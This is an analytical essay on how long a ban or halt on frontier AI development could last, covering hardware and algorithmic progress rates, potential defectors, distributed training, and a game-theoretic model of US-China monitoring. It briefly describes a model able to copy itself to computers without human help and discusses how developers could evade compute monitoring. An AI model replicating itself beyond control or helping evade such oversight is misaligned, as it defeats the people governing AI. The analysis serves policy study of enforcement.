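Phone sales have paid for much of the progress in chip manufacturing. Phone chips were the first high-volume products to use the 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer processes of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Nvidia's H100 AI chip uses a version of the 5-nanometer process, which phones had adopted two years earlier. People would keep buying phones during a halt, so this funding would continue.

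Spending on AI hardware has gone mainly into technology that phones hardly need, such as very fast stacked memory and the connections that let thousands of chips work as one. Under a ban, demand from gaming would still fund part of this work, because graphics cards do the same kind of parallel arithmetic as AI chips. Scientific supercomputers also need fast memory and connections, though many simulations require more precise arithmetic than AI does. Armed forces buy far fewer chips than consumers do, but they can pay high prices and might want the designs that a halt restricts.

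These customers probably could not sustain the present pace. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. An industry that had just lost its richest customer would struggle to keep increasing its research. An improvement of 10 percent a year, or *h* = 1.1, therefore seems plausible under a ban that closed most AI data centers.

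Under the milder proposals, companies that run permitted AI products would still want cheaper and faster chips, so *h* might stay near 1.3, an older Epoch AI estimate that Peter Barnett uses for the normal rate. The public would give up less under a halt that let these companies keep operating, but the companies would help pay for the chips that eventually undermine the halt.

A ban could also make chips cheaper at first. Companies that could no longer train frontier models would have spare chips, and might sell many second-hand unless governments took charge of them.

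### Models that can already do research

A halt that began now would leave behind AI systems that can do part of the research that drives algorithmic progress, including open-weight models that nobody could withdraw. If a halt had begun in 2015, that progress would have depended on human researchers alone.

How much these systems speed up research is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues collect several figures from 2026. Technical workers told METR that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from the company's Mythos Preview model, though people tend to overestimate such gains. Anthropic's contributors also merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in a July note for METR that this implies individual researchers have gained more than twofold. However, faster coding does not necessarily speed up discoveries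 by the same amount.

METR (2026) measured this more directly in July by having AI agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun without human help. Human contestants needed roughly $2,500 worth of labor for each 1 percent improvement. The best agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, cost less per 1 percent improvement for the first few thousand dollars, but found little more after that. Agents running on older models made no real progress.

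Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most of these runs. METR thinks a better setup would have needed fewer of them, but AI researchers, like human ones, still need chips to test their ideas, and they also need chips to run on. One copy of a model as large as Kimi K2.5 would take up all sixteen of the small company's H100s and leave none for experiments. A smaller model would leave more computing capacity for experiments but would probably be a worse researcher.

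The July results probably understate what AI can do now. By November, METR found that public models usually matched or beat skilled humans on its coding and optimization tasks. If open-weight models are still about four months behind the frontier, anyone can now download a model roughly as good as the best ones in METR's July trial.

The value of all this labor during a halt depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. Researchers could easily make up for a lack of computing power in the first version, but hardly at all in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The AI Futures Project leans toward the second answer. It estimates that a hundred times as much coding labor would only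 double research effort, about the same gain it expects from six times the computing power for experiments.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists some ways around the shortage. Researchers could learn to predict more from small experiments, use fewer resources per experiment, or work on methods that require fewer experiments. A halt would give human and AI researchers a strong reason to try all of these.

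An effective halt would, however, stop AI from repeatedly improving itself. Better models now help find better algorithms, which developers use to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this loop would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, made research at least 15 percent more productive. Even if Anthropic's fourfold figure is right, they estimate that the actual gain is about 9 percent per point, though they think it is rising. During a halt, developers could still find better algorithms but could not legally use them to train a stronger model. Existing AI systems would still speed up research, but that boost would grow only as people found better ways to use them or could afford to run more copies.

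### The sixteen chips at slower rates

With *a* = 1.3, the rate suggested by the speedrun's invented ideas, and *h* = 1.1, the 2,500-fold gap takes much longer to close:

t = ln 2,500 ÷ ln(1.3 × 1.1) = 7.82 ÷ 0.358 ≈ 22 years.

At *a* = 3 and *h* = 1.35, the wait was 5.6 years. Other combinations give these waits:

| Yearly algorithmic progress (a) | What might produce it | Years at h = 1.1 | Years at h = 1.3 |
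|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | No progress in algorithms | 82 | 30 |
| 1.2 | Experiments cut a hundredfold | 28 | 18 |
| 1.3 | A small community using only its own ideas | 22 | 15 |
| 1.55 | Experiments cut tenfold | 15 | 11 |
| 3.0 | No slowdown in algorithms | 7 | 6 |

If a ban slows algorithmic progress to 1.3× a year, the gap between the two hardware rates makes a difference of seven years, compared with about one year if algorithms improve 3× a year. Slowing the chip industry therefore becomes much more useful once algorithmic research has slowed.

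The table assumes constant rates, but under Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would keep slowing if the computing power for experiments stayed frozen. If progress starts at 3× a year and *h* = 1.1, the wait under that model is about 21 years if β is 0.4 and about 42 years if β is 1.

Other effects could shorten the wait. If existing AI systems doubled the research effort, *a* would rise from 1.3 to about 1.7, and the company would wait 13 years instead of 22. If a glut of second-hand chips cut prices tenfold when the halt began, the wait would be 15 years. With both, it would be about nine years, not much longer than some estimates of the wait without a ban. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell 600-fold between 2019 and January 2026, or about 2.5× a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware.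 At that rate, the gap would close in eight and a half years.

A ban could plausibly lengthen the wait from about six years to between nine and forty years. The range is wide largely because nobody has observed AI research without rapidly growing computing power.

AI companies could narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing power and compare the results, which would show how well one can replace the other. To save money, the companies could use AI agents in place of human teams, or ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips. The companies could also help by publishing how much computation they have used for each model since 2024 and how they divide their research budgets, and researchers could help by measuring algorithmic progress separately at small and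 large scales.

None of these studies would reproduce the isolation of a halt. An experiment could approximate it by giving a team a fixed set of chips and an open-weight model, cutting the team off from new outside research for a year or two, and measuring how much more efficient its training became. For hardware, the most useful evidence would be a breakdown of chipmakers' research spending by the products whose sales fund it, and prices for the kinds of chips that could still be sold under a ban.

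## Who could break a halt as the cost falls

The company with sixteen chips would be one of the last actors able to break a halt. A few states and large firms could do it from the first day, and many others would become able to long before a small company could. The halt fails if any one of them builds a forbidden system, so whether it lasts depends on how many actors can afford to build one and how tempted each of them is.

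### From large states to small groups

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the usual order in which a capability spreads. The companies that spend most on training reach it first. As costs fall, organizations with moderate budgets can reproduce it, and eventually academics, small collectives and individuals can too. Image recognition has already spread to individuals. Training a system to label photographs from a standard test with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

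As a rough benchmark for frontier AI, completing Grok 4's training run in a year would take about 40,000 H100s, which cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. The table shows how long buyers with less money would have to wait to afford the same result, first at a pace of progress like today's (*a* = 3, *h* = 1.35) and then at a pace that a ban might produce (*a* = 1.3, *h* = 1.1).

| Budget for chips | H100s at 2025 prices | Typical buyer | Wait at today's pace | Wait at the slower pace |
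|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 40,000 | Major states, the largest technology companies | None | None |
| $100 million | 4,000 | Medium-sized states, large companies | 1.6 years | 6 years |
| $10 million | 400 | Mid-sized companies, rich individuals | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| $1 million | 40 | Small companies | 5 years | 19 years |
| $400,000 | 16 | Small groups | 5.6 years | 22 years |

If a dangerous system took a hundred times as much computation as Grok 4, which is not itself the danger, every wait at the slower pace would be 13 years longer, and even the largest buyers would need more chips or more time.

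Large states already have the chips, electricity and experts. They hold back mainly because they fear discovery and their rivals' response. Their projects are easy to detect because they use so much electricity. Forty thousand H100s draw about 28 megawatts before cooling, enough to supply about 22,000 households at the ratio given in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), which equates 100 megawatts with the needs of 80,000 households. The biggest sites are far easier to detect. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares data centers planned by xAI and OpenAI, at 1.2 to 1.5 gigawatts, with the world's largest aluminum smelters.

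Recruiting might also expose a secret government program. Peter Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* that few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so outsiders might notice if a government recruited many of them. But governments would still be strongly tempted to try. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite writers who think that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Large companies have the same skills as states but less freedom, because a government that supports the halt can seize their data centers and arrest their managers.

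Electricity soon stops being much of an obstacle for medium-sized states and ordinary companies. Four hundred H100s use about as much as 220 households. Chips remain an obstacle because these buyers can't make their own. A handful of factories make virtually all advanced chips, and nobody else can quickly learn how. According to Peter Barnett, most of the world's AI computing power is in American data centers, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast, and smuggling adds chips that leave no formal record.

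Skill is the other barrier at this level. Pilz and colleagues stress that a large training run is hard to engineer, and that the leading companies have stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI described GPT-2 in detail in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. This knowledge now spreads mainly when employees change jobs, and a halt would leave many of them looking for work. Data is a weaker barrier, since anyone can download large public collections of text.

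Small groups would be the last to become able to break a halt. Sixteen H100s draw about as much power as nine homes, so neither the electricity use nor the size of the site would reveal such a project. The group would still need chips and some expertise, though existing AI models could supply part of the expertise. If each run takes a year, the group could make few mistakes and still succeed. Its members would also risk long prison sentences under laws like the ones that Sanders, Casar and ControlAI propose. That threat deters most people, but as the cost falls, it would have to deter a more varied set of people. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small collectives to use AI for a wider range of purposes than companies do, and no company or government might consider some of those purposes.

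### Why a halt takes away the leaders' advantage

Normally, falling costs help the leaders as well as everyone else. Pilz and colleagues express this in a formula:

performance = f_a(f_h(i)),

where *i* is the money spent on training, f_h converts dollars into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better algorithms raise f_a. Hold performance fixed, and the money needed to reach it falls. This is the *access effect*, which lets more actors reach a given capability. Hold the money fixed, and performance rises. This is the *performance effect*, which lets rich actors move on to something better. Pilz and colleagues took the distinction from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied it to AI systems that learn from less data.

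The performance effect offers some protection. By the time a small group can train a model that finds security holes in software, the leading companies should have a better one, which they can use to find and repair the holes first. They will also probably have encountered the danger earlier and had time to warn others. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable model of proteins could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one.

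Under a halt, falling costs still let more people train a model of a given capability (the access effect), but those who obey the law can no longer train better models for the same money (the performance effect). This resembles what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. For example, computers have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the leaders in that field had almost nothing left to gain and others caught up. A halt sets its ceiling by law, so a defector can exceed it by breaking the law.

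A defector starts below that ceiling, so the authorities have stronger AI until it matches the best models that existed when the halt began. Once the defector's system surpasses those models, no lawful system is as strong. The authorities would still have far more computing power. If a model needs sixteen H100s, a data center equivalent to 1.5 million of them could run over 90,000 copies, while the small company could run one. The extra copies would help with work they can share, such as checking software for flaws. They might help less against a system that generates attacks the older models cannot predict. Pilz and colleagues also note that in direct competition, such as financial trading, a small lead in performance can bring a very large reward, so a defector might not have to surpass the older models by much.

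### The most optimistic actor decides

Some defectors would be greedy or afraid of a rival. Others might sincerely believe that they were helping humanity, and an influential philosophical argument implies that well-meaning actors alone could break a halt. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Each member can take some action that affects everyone, and has to judge for herself whether it would do good. If it would in fact do harm, the person who most overestimates its value may go ahead anyway.

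In their model, the action has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents estimates *V* with an independent random error. An agent acts if her estimate is above zero. When *V* is negative, the probability that at least one agent acts by mistake is

P = 1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(−V) is the probability that a single agent's error is too small to make the action look good. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the action is harmful, with *V* = −1. One agent acting alone makes the mistake 16 percent of the time. With four agents, the chance that someone does is about 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. None of them has to be biased or selfish. A group's average estimate tends to get more accurate as the group grows, but its highest estimate gets further from the truth, and here the highest estimate decides.

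Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

Agents can escape the curse if they take it into account. An agent who is ready to act should ask why nobody else has, and conclude that her own estimate is probably too high. In one version of the model, two agents do best if each acts only when she estimates the value to be above 0.54. With four agents, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* offers this as its main correction to discussions of the curse, which often treat it as a flaw in any group. The correction would help a halt only if potential defectors were willing to doubt their own estimates in this way. Someone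 who thinks the rest of the world stopped out of irrational fear will not treat its restraint as evidence that she is wrong.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and argues that society gains from people who act without its consent. Its best evidence is a point that Bostrom and colleagues concede: much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. They reply that the successes may be easier to remember, and that other pressures to conform may have been too strong in the past. For AI, the more important reply is that past mavericks seldom risked everyone's life. If superintelligence is as dangerous as supporters of a halt believe, even a good average record would not justify taking that risk.

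Laws can also lift the unilateralist's curse, because they replace many separate judgments with one. But when each country makes its own law, the curse applies to countries instead, and the most optimistic one is likely to permit what the others forbid. Bostrom and colleagues show that the same problem arises in reverse when any member of a group can block a decision. If ending a conditional halt took the consent of every government, the most pessimistic government could keep it going after the others had good reason to think AI was safe.

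### Five states or five hundred groups

A simple calculation shows how much the number of actors matters. If each of *N* actors has the same yearly chance *p* of defecting, and each decides independently, then

chance of no defection in t years = (1 − p)^(N × t).

If five capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance of defecting in any year, the chance that none of them defects over 50 years is 0.995^250, or about 29 percent. If 500 capable groups each have a 0.01 percent chance per year, the chance that none of them defects over the same period is 0.9999^25,000, or about 8 percent. Each group is fifty times less likely to defect than each state, but there are a hundred times as many groups, so their combined risk is about 5 percent per year, compared with 2.5 percent for the states. If both the states and the groups are capable throughout, the halt has about a 2 percent chance of lasting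 50 years without a defection.

In practice the groups would become able to defect later than the states. If the states could defect from the start but the groups only after 20 years, the chance of no defection in 50 years would be about 6 percent. Keeping the groups out for another ten years would raise it to about 10 percent. Better policing could do more. If the authorities stopped nine in ten of the groups' attempts before they produced anything, the chance of 50 years without a successful defection by the groups, leaving the states aside, would rise from 8 percent to 78 percent.

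The yearly chances are invented, since nobody has the data to estimate them. The assumption that the actors decide independently is also doubtful, because governments read the same research and react to the same events. They may all be tempted to defect at the same time, or none of them may be. In the extreme case where five states always act together, they amount to a single actor, and the chance of no defection in 50 years rises from 29 to 78 percent.

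A more realistic case lies between these extremes. Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm, with each state's yearly chance of defecting at 0.1 percent, or tense, with the chance at 0.9 percent. The average is still 0.5 percent, but the probability that no state defects in 50 years is now 44 percent. Varying the 500 groups' chances in the same proportions raises the corresponding probability for them from 8 to 31 percent. Shared influences make long periods without defections more likely, but they also make defections cluster, and several at once would be harder to stop than one.

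A shared shock can also add to the total risk, not just redistribute it. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which set off the British program. If each year brought a 1 percent chance of a crisis that would certainly make at least one state defect, the original 29 percent chance of the halt lasting would fall to 17 percent. Because actors also watch each other, a false rumor of a secret project could provoke a real one, while the arrest of one group might deter a dozen others.

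### Training on many small clusters

Rules based on computing power work best when a large training run needs a large building. Developers have been weakening that link by training models on chips in several places. Kryś and colleagues distinguish two forms. In *distributed training*, one organization coordinates several distant data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In *decentralized training*, many contributors pool their computers over the internet, ideally with nobody in charge.

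Both usually give each site its own copy of the model and a share of the training data. The sites then exchange updates to their copies. Until recently they had to do this constantly, which required very fast connections, but newer methods can cut the traffic by a factor of about 500. Startups have trained models with around 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

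Distributed training threatens a compute threshold because a run above the limit could be split across clusters that are each too small for the rules to cover. Such a run could also be harder to stop, because a network in which the computers coordinate directly, with no central server, has no obvious owner to prosecute or switch to turn off. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no project had yet built a fully decentralized system, though some aimed to.

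*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also cites Mueller, who goes too far in arguing that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would therefore take total control of the world's networked computers. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new training methods change where the chips can be, while the amount of computation stays the same or rises. Someone still has to own tens of thousands of chips, and governments can track chips when factories sell them.

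So far the decentralized projects are also small. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest at about a thousandth of the computation used for Grok 4. These projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, because they would struggle to gather enough computing power. The best precedent is Folding@home, for which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a twenty-fifth of the computation used for Grok 4, and not all of that capacity would have suited AI.

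Spreading training across sites also wastes computation. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the computation by a third, and a naive extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computation as a single data center. With that penalty, a network the size of Folding@home would fall short of the computation used to train Grok 4 by a factor of 150. Algorithms improving 1.3-fold a year would close the gap in about 19 years, but a volunteer network that large has to recruit in public, which a forbidden project could hardly do. States and companies with several private sites are therefore the more serious concern.

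### How governments could lose the ability to stop AI

Defection is only one way a halt could become unenforceable. Peter Barnett lists 15 "pathways" by which governments could lose the option of restraining AI and sorts them into four groups.

| Group | Pathways | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new production; developers get around the monitoring of chips | None |
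| Training thresholds | Distributed training; better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer inference; failed limits on research | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer inference |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can run without people | All three |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; the influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement; geopolitical change | None |

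The judgments about what governments could reverse are Peter Barnett's own, but most are easy to follow. A government can reverse a decision about inspections, but it cannot erase public knowledge of a published algorithm or recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. He thinks lost chips would be difficult to find again, and that finding them might become practically impossible if they spread widely enough.

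The pathways can also make one another worse. Distributed training and better algorithms both become more dangerous if governments lose track of chips, because there is more unmonitored hardware to use them on. If states refuse inspections, limits on research can fail, which allows further progress in distributed training. Inspectors then have to search smaller sites, which gives states more reason to refuse inspections. Peter Barnett thinks eight of the 14 other pathways could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. He rates only two of the eight, evading chip monitoring and refusing inspections, as reversible, but a dangerous model that resulted from either would be almost impossible to undo. He adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and that governments may recognize one only after passing it.

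### After someone has trained a dangerous model

Before anyone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of large data centers. Afterwards they have to worry about every cluster that could run it, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did.

Deleting the model would not be enough, because nobody knows how to prove to other countries that no copy survives. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also creates copies on many machines, along with versions saved along the way. A developer could secretly keep a copy more easily than an outsider could steal one. Peter Barnett therefore thinks the developer would have to be kept under surveillance, and that even this might come too late.

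If the developer published the model, governments would have to control who can run it, which might be effectively impossible. A model that could obtain computers and copy itself to them without human help would be worse. Peter Barnett cites a RAND report that considers shutting down the internet or using high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to destroy electronics, and he doubts that either would be sure to work.

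Governments might have little time to act after the first dangerous model appears before equivalents spread. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI safety institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack and defense. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. If a halt began a year after the first dangerous model appeared, an equivalent might therefore already be on thousands of computers.

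Kryś and colleagues find some reassurance in the fact that running a model on a large scale takes specialized chips that most people cannot afford, even if they have its parameters. A group with sixteen H100s and a stolen model might run a single copy, which would limit a criminal who needed thousands of AI workers. One copy would still be enough for someone who needed the answer to one dangerous question.

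Peter Barnett also defines "catastrophically dangerous" broadly, to include models that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help build such a model, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing system qualifies, so people could keep using today's AI during a halt. That assumption is harder to defend now that public models rival skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. If helping with AI research is enough to make a model dangerous, part of the window he describes may already have passed.

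### The case that small actors will stay far behind

This list of possible defectors is probably too long. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead even if decentralized training succeeds, because those companies can adopt any improvement that works. Fast memory can also make up almost half the cost of the best chips, which gives rich buyers an advantage.

The theory is less clear. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that extra computation brings smaller and smaller gains, so models trained on a small, fixed budget will eventually come close to the best. A follow-up, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that this depends on how one measures ability. On a test with a maximum score, rich and poor developers both approach 100 percent and the gap disappears. But if what matters has no maximum,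 such as the length of the task a model can complete, the leaders can stay ahead forever. The gap then closes only if ability grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation.

Even on the same test, whether a cheap model is good enough can depend on how reliable it needs to be. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving a model's error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. Someone who needs a model to be right 99 percent of the time will soon find a cheap one good enough, while someone who needs each further tenfold cut in errors will always want the most expensive.

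But this argument depends on the leaders spending more and more, which a halt would forbid. If the legal frontier stays fixed, a defector whose methods and chips keep improving will eventually catch up with it on any of these measures.

The best reason to expect that small groups would pose little threat for the first decade or two of a halt is that they might gain little from better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest past advances helped large training runs much more than small ones, and small groups would benefit little if the next advances follow the same pattern. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough computing power to exploit it. A small company would then have to wait for cheaper chips alone, which would take 30 to 82 years at the rates a ban might produce. The real effect is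 probably less extreme, since a long halt would push researchers toward methods that suit small runs.

Richer actors could afford a large run sooner. A buyer with $100 million needs only a tenfold fall in cost to afford a run like Grok 4's, and cheaper chips alone would provide that in 9 years at *h* = 1.3 or 24 years at *h* = 1.1. The largest states could already afford one. Even if small actors never became a threat, the halt would have only a 29 percent chance of reaching its fiftieth year without a defection by one of the five states in the earlier calculation.

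## How long two rival powers could keep a halt

The 0.5 percent yearly chance of defection in the earlier calculation was a guess. Any worldwide halt would depend on agreement between the United States and China, and in 2026 the economist Li Gan and the AI Futures Project each tried to estimate how long a halt between the two could hold. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* works through an example in which a halt stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July, estimates that a country using hidden chips to cheat would need more than a decade to get decisively ahead.

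Both estimates depend on the response window, the time other parties have to detect cheating and act before it succeeds. When the window is long, a country that cheats will probably be caught early and gain little. As the window shrinks, cheating becomes more tempting and the other side has more reason to fear it.

### Why a frozen gap does not freeze the clock

In Gan's example, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower. Both stop developing more capable AI when AI systems can do the work of a machine-learning engineer, but continue their safety research. The gap in capability therefore stays the same. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart its own program before the follower catches up.

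The follower advances in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + δ × remaining gap.

The second term represents ideas that reach the follower from the leader. Gan's value for δ is 10.6 percent, so each month the follower closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by learning what the leader already knows. This learning accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress at first, but it contributes less as the gap closes. The follower then has to rely mostly on its own research, which is why it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

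If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed, the relation would be

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u,

where *u* is the follower's initial progress from the leader's ideas divided by its progress from its own research. With u = 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in exactly the length of the lead.

But the follower's own research speeds up during the halt, because Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. In the model, four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so the speed of the follower's own research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the halt has the same gap to close as one that cheats on the first day, but its own research starts out twice as fast, so it catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12. If it starts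 after two years, its own research is four times as fast and it needs 5.74 months. The catch-up time doesn't halve each time the follower's research speed doubles, because ideas from the leader still arrive at the same rate.

An inspector who looked only at the two countries' AI systems would see no change over those two years, even though the time to respond would have fallen by more than half.

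### The four payoffs

To find out when the halt stops being worth keeping, Gan gives each country a payoff for each of four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | It advances in secret and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Cooperation | Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Contested race | Both countries advance | 1.0 |
| Waiting | It keeps pausing while the rival advances | 0.6 |

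The values come from a few simple assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country and sole strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries split evenly unless one of them breaks out. The chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent if neither advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Then

cooperation = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
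breakout = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
contested race = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
waiting = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

The two rival powers face a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather pause together than race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Each can believably threaten to restart if it catches the other cheating, because racing is better for it than pausing alone.

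Monitoring has to pass two tests. It must make cheating unattractive, and it must cost less than the halt is worth. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret program at an average rate of *m* findings a month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that the program escapes discovery for the whole window is e^(−mw). A cheater gets 3.2 if it escapes and 1.0 if it does not, so cheating does not pay as long as

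e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5.

Rearranged, this becomes

m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383.

The shorter the window, the more monitoring the countries need. But cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to each of them than a race, and Gan sets the price of monitoring at 27 for each finding a month. The most that both will pay for is therefore

m = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 findings a month,

or one every 18 months on average. Combining the two limits gives the shortest window at which the halt can hold:

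w = 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months in month 18.9 of the halt. After that, enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost more than the countries gain from cooperating.

| Month of the halt | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperation after paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
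| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the value of cooperation has fallen below the value of a race (1.0), so both countries would rather end the halt.

Deterrence in this model is weak. At the start of the halt, the required monitoring would have only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. Even if both countries adopted the most monitoring they would accept, a secret program that began on the first day would escape discovery about half the time. A government that accepts Gan's payoffs still wouldn't cheat, even with a 32 percent chance of being caught, because getting caught would lower its payoff by 1.5 and succeeding would raise it by only 0.7. A government that thought AI less dangerous than Gan assumes would be harder to deter.

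### What moves the date

The date of 18.9 months is very sensitive to the price and speed of enforcement, and to how closely matched the two countries are.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the halt can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot start |
| The leader takes one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
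| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower gets only 41 percent of its initial progress from the leader | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

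Halving the cost of monitoring lengthens the halt more than any other change in the table. It could even extend the halt past month 31.8, because Gan's example is a 36-month pause and by then a cheater would not have time to catch up before the pause is due to end.

Shared safety research makes cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, the risk of catastrophe falls by 32 percent if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying that cut to the 10 percent risk in the payoffs lowers it to 6.8 percent and raises the value of cooperation to 2.6. Both countries are then willing to pay for more monitoring and are less tempted to cheat, so the halt can hold with a window of only 5.44 months. This benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises the price of monitoring by more than about 27 percent.

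Closely matched rivals have a harder time keeping a halt. A follower with the leader's computing power that relies entirely on its own research erases a six-month lead in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so how long the halt can last depends on how large a lead is decisive. The halt cannot start if six months is enough, but it can hold for almost 23 months if the cheater needs an 18-month lead.

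How long a halt can last also depends on how each country expects to do in a race, because the one that expects to do worse has less to gain from cooperating. In Gan's model, each country has the same share of control under cooperation as in a contested race, so a follower that expects a 45 percent share has less to protect and more to win by breaking out of the halt. If the follower expects 55 percent, the halt can hold for 25.7 months.

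### How far to trust the 19 months

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring to illustrate the argument, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The payoffs also reflect milder dangers than those elsewhere in the paper. In Gan's main simulation, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At that risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart is not believable. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the halt can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a version where a race carries a 28 percent risk, cooperation is worth so little that the halt lasts only a few days at the original price of monitoring.

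Gan points out that another assumption, that a cheater wins as soon as it draws level with the frozen leader, might not be true. In one run, the follower cheats from the start while the leader waits out the full 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts, in month 39.6. Overtaking early would decide the race only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to attack the leader's data centers or steal its technology.

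The model has only two players, so it ignores the possibility that a third state or small defector could break the halt. It also covers only one round of decisions. Renewing the halt repeatedly might make cooperation easier, since a country that cheats would lose the benefits of later agreements. False alarms and hidden monitoring could make cooperation harder. The price of monitoring leaves out what a government loses by letting its rival inspect sensitive sites. Even when the halt can hold, both countries could end up racing, because racing is also a stable outcome of the game.

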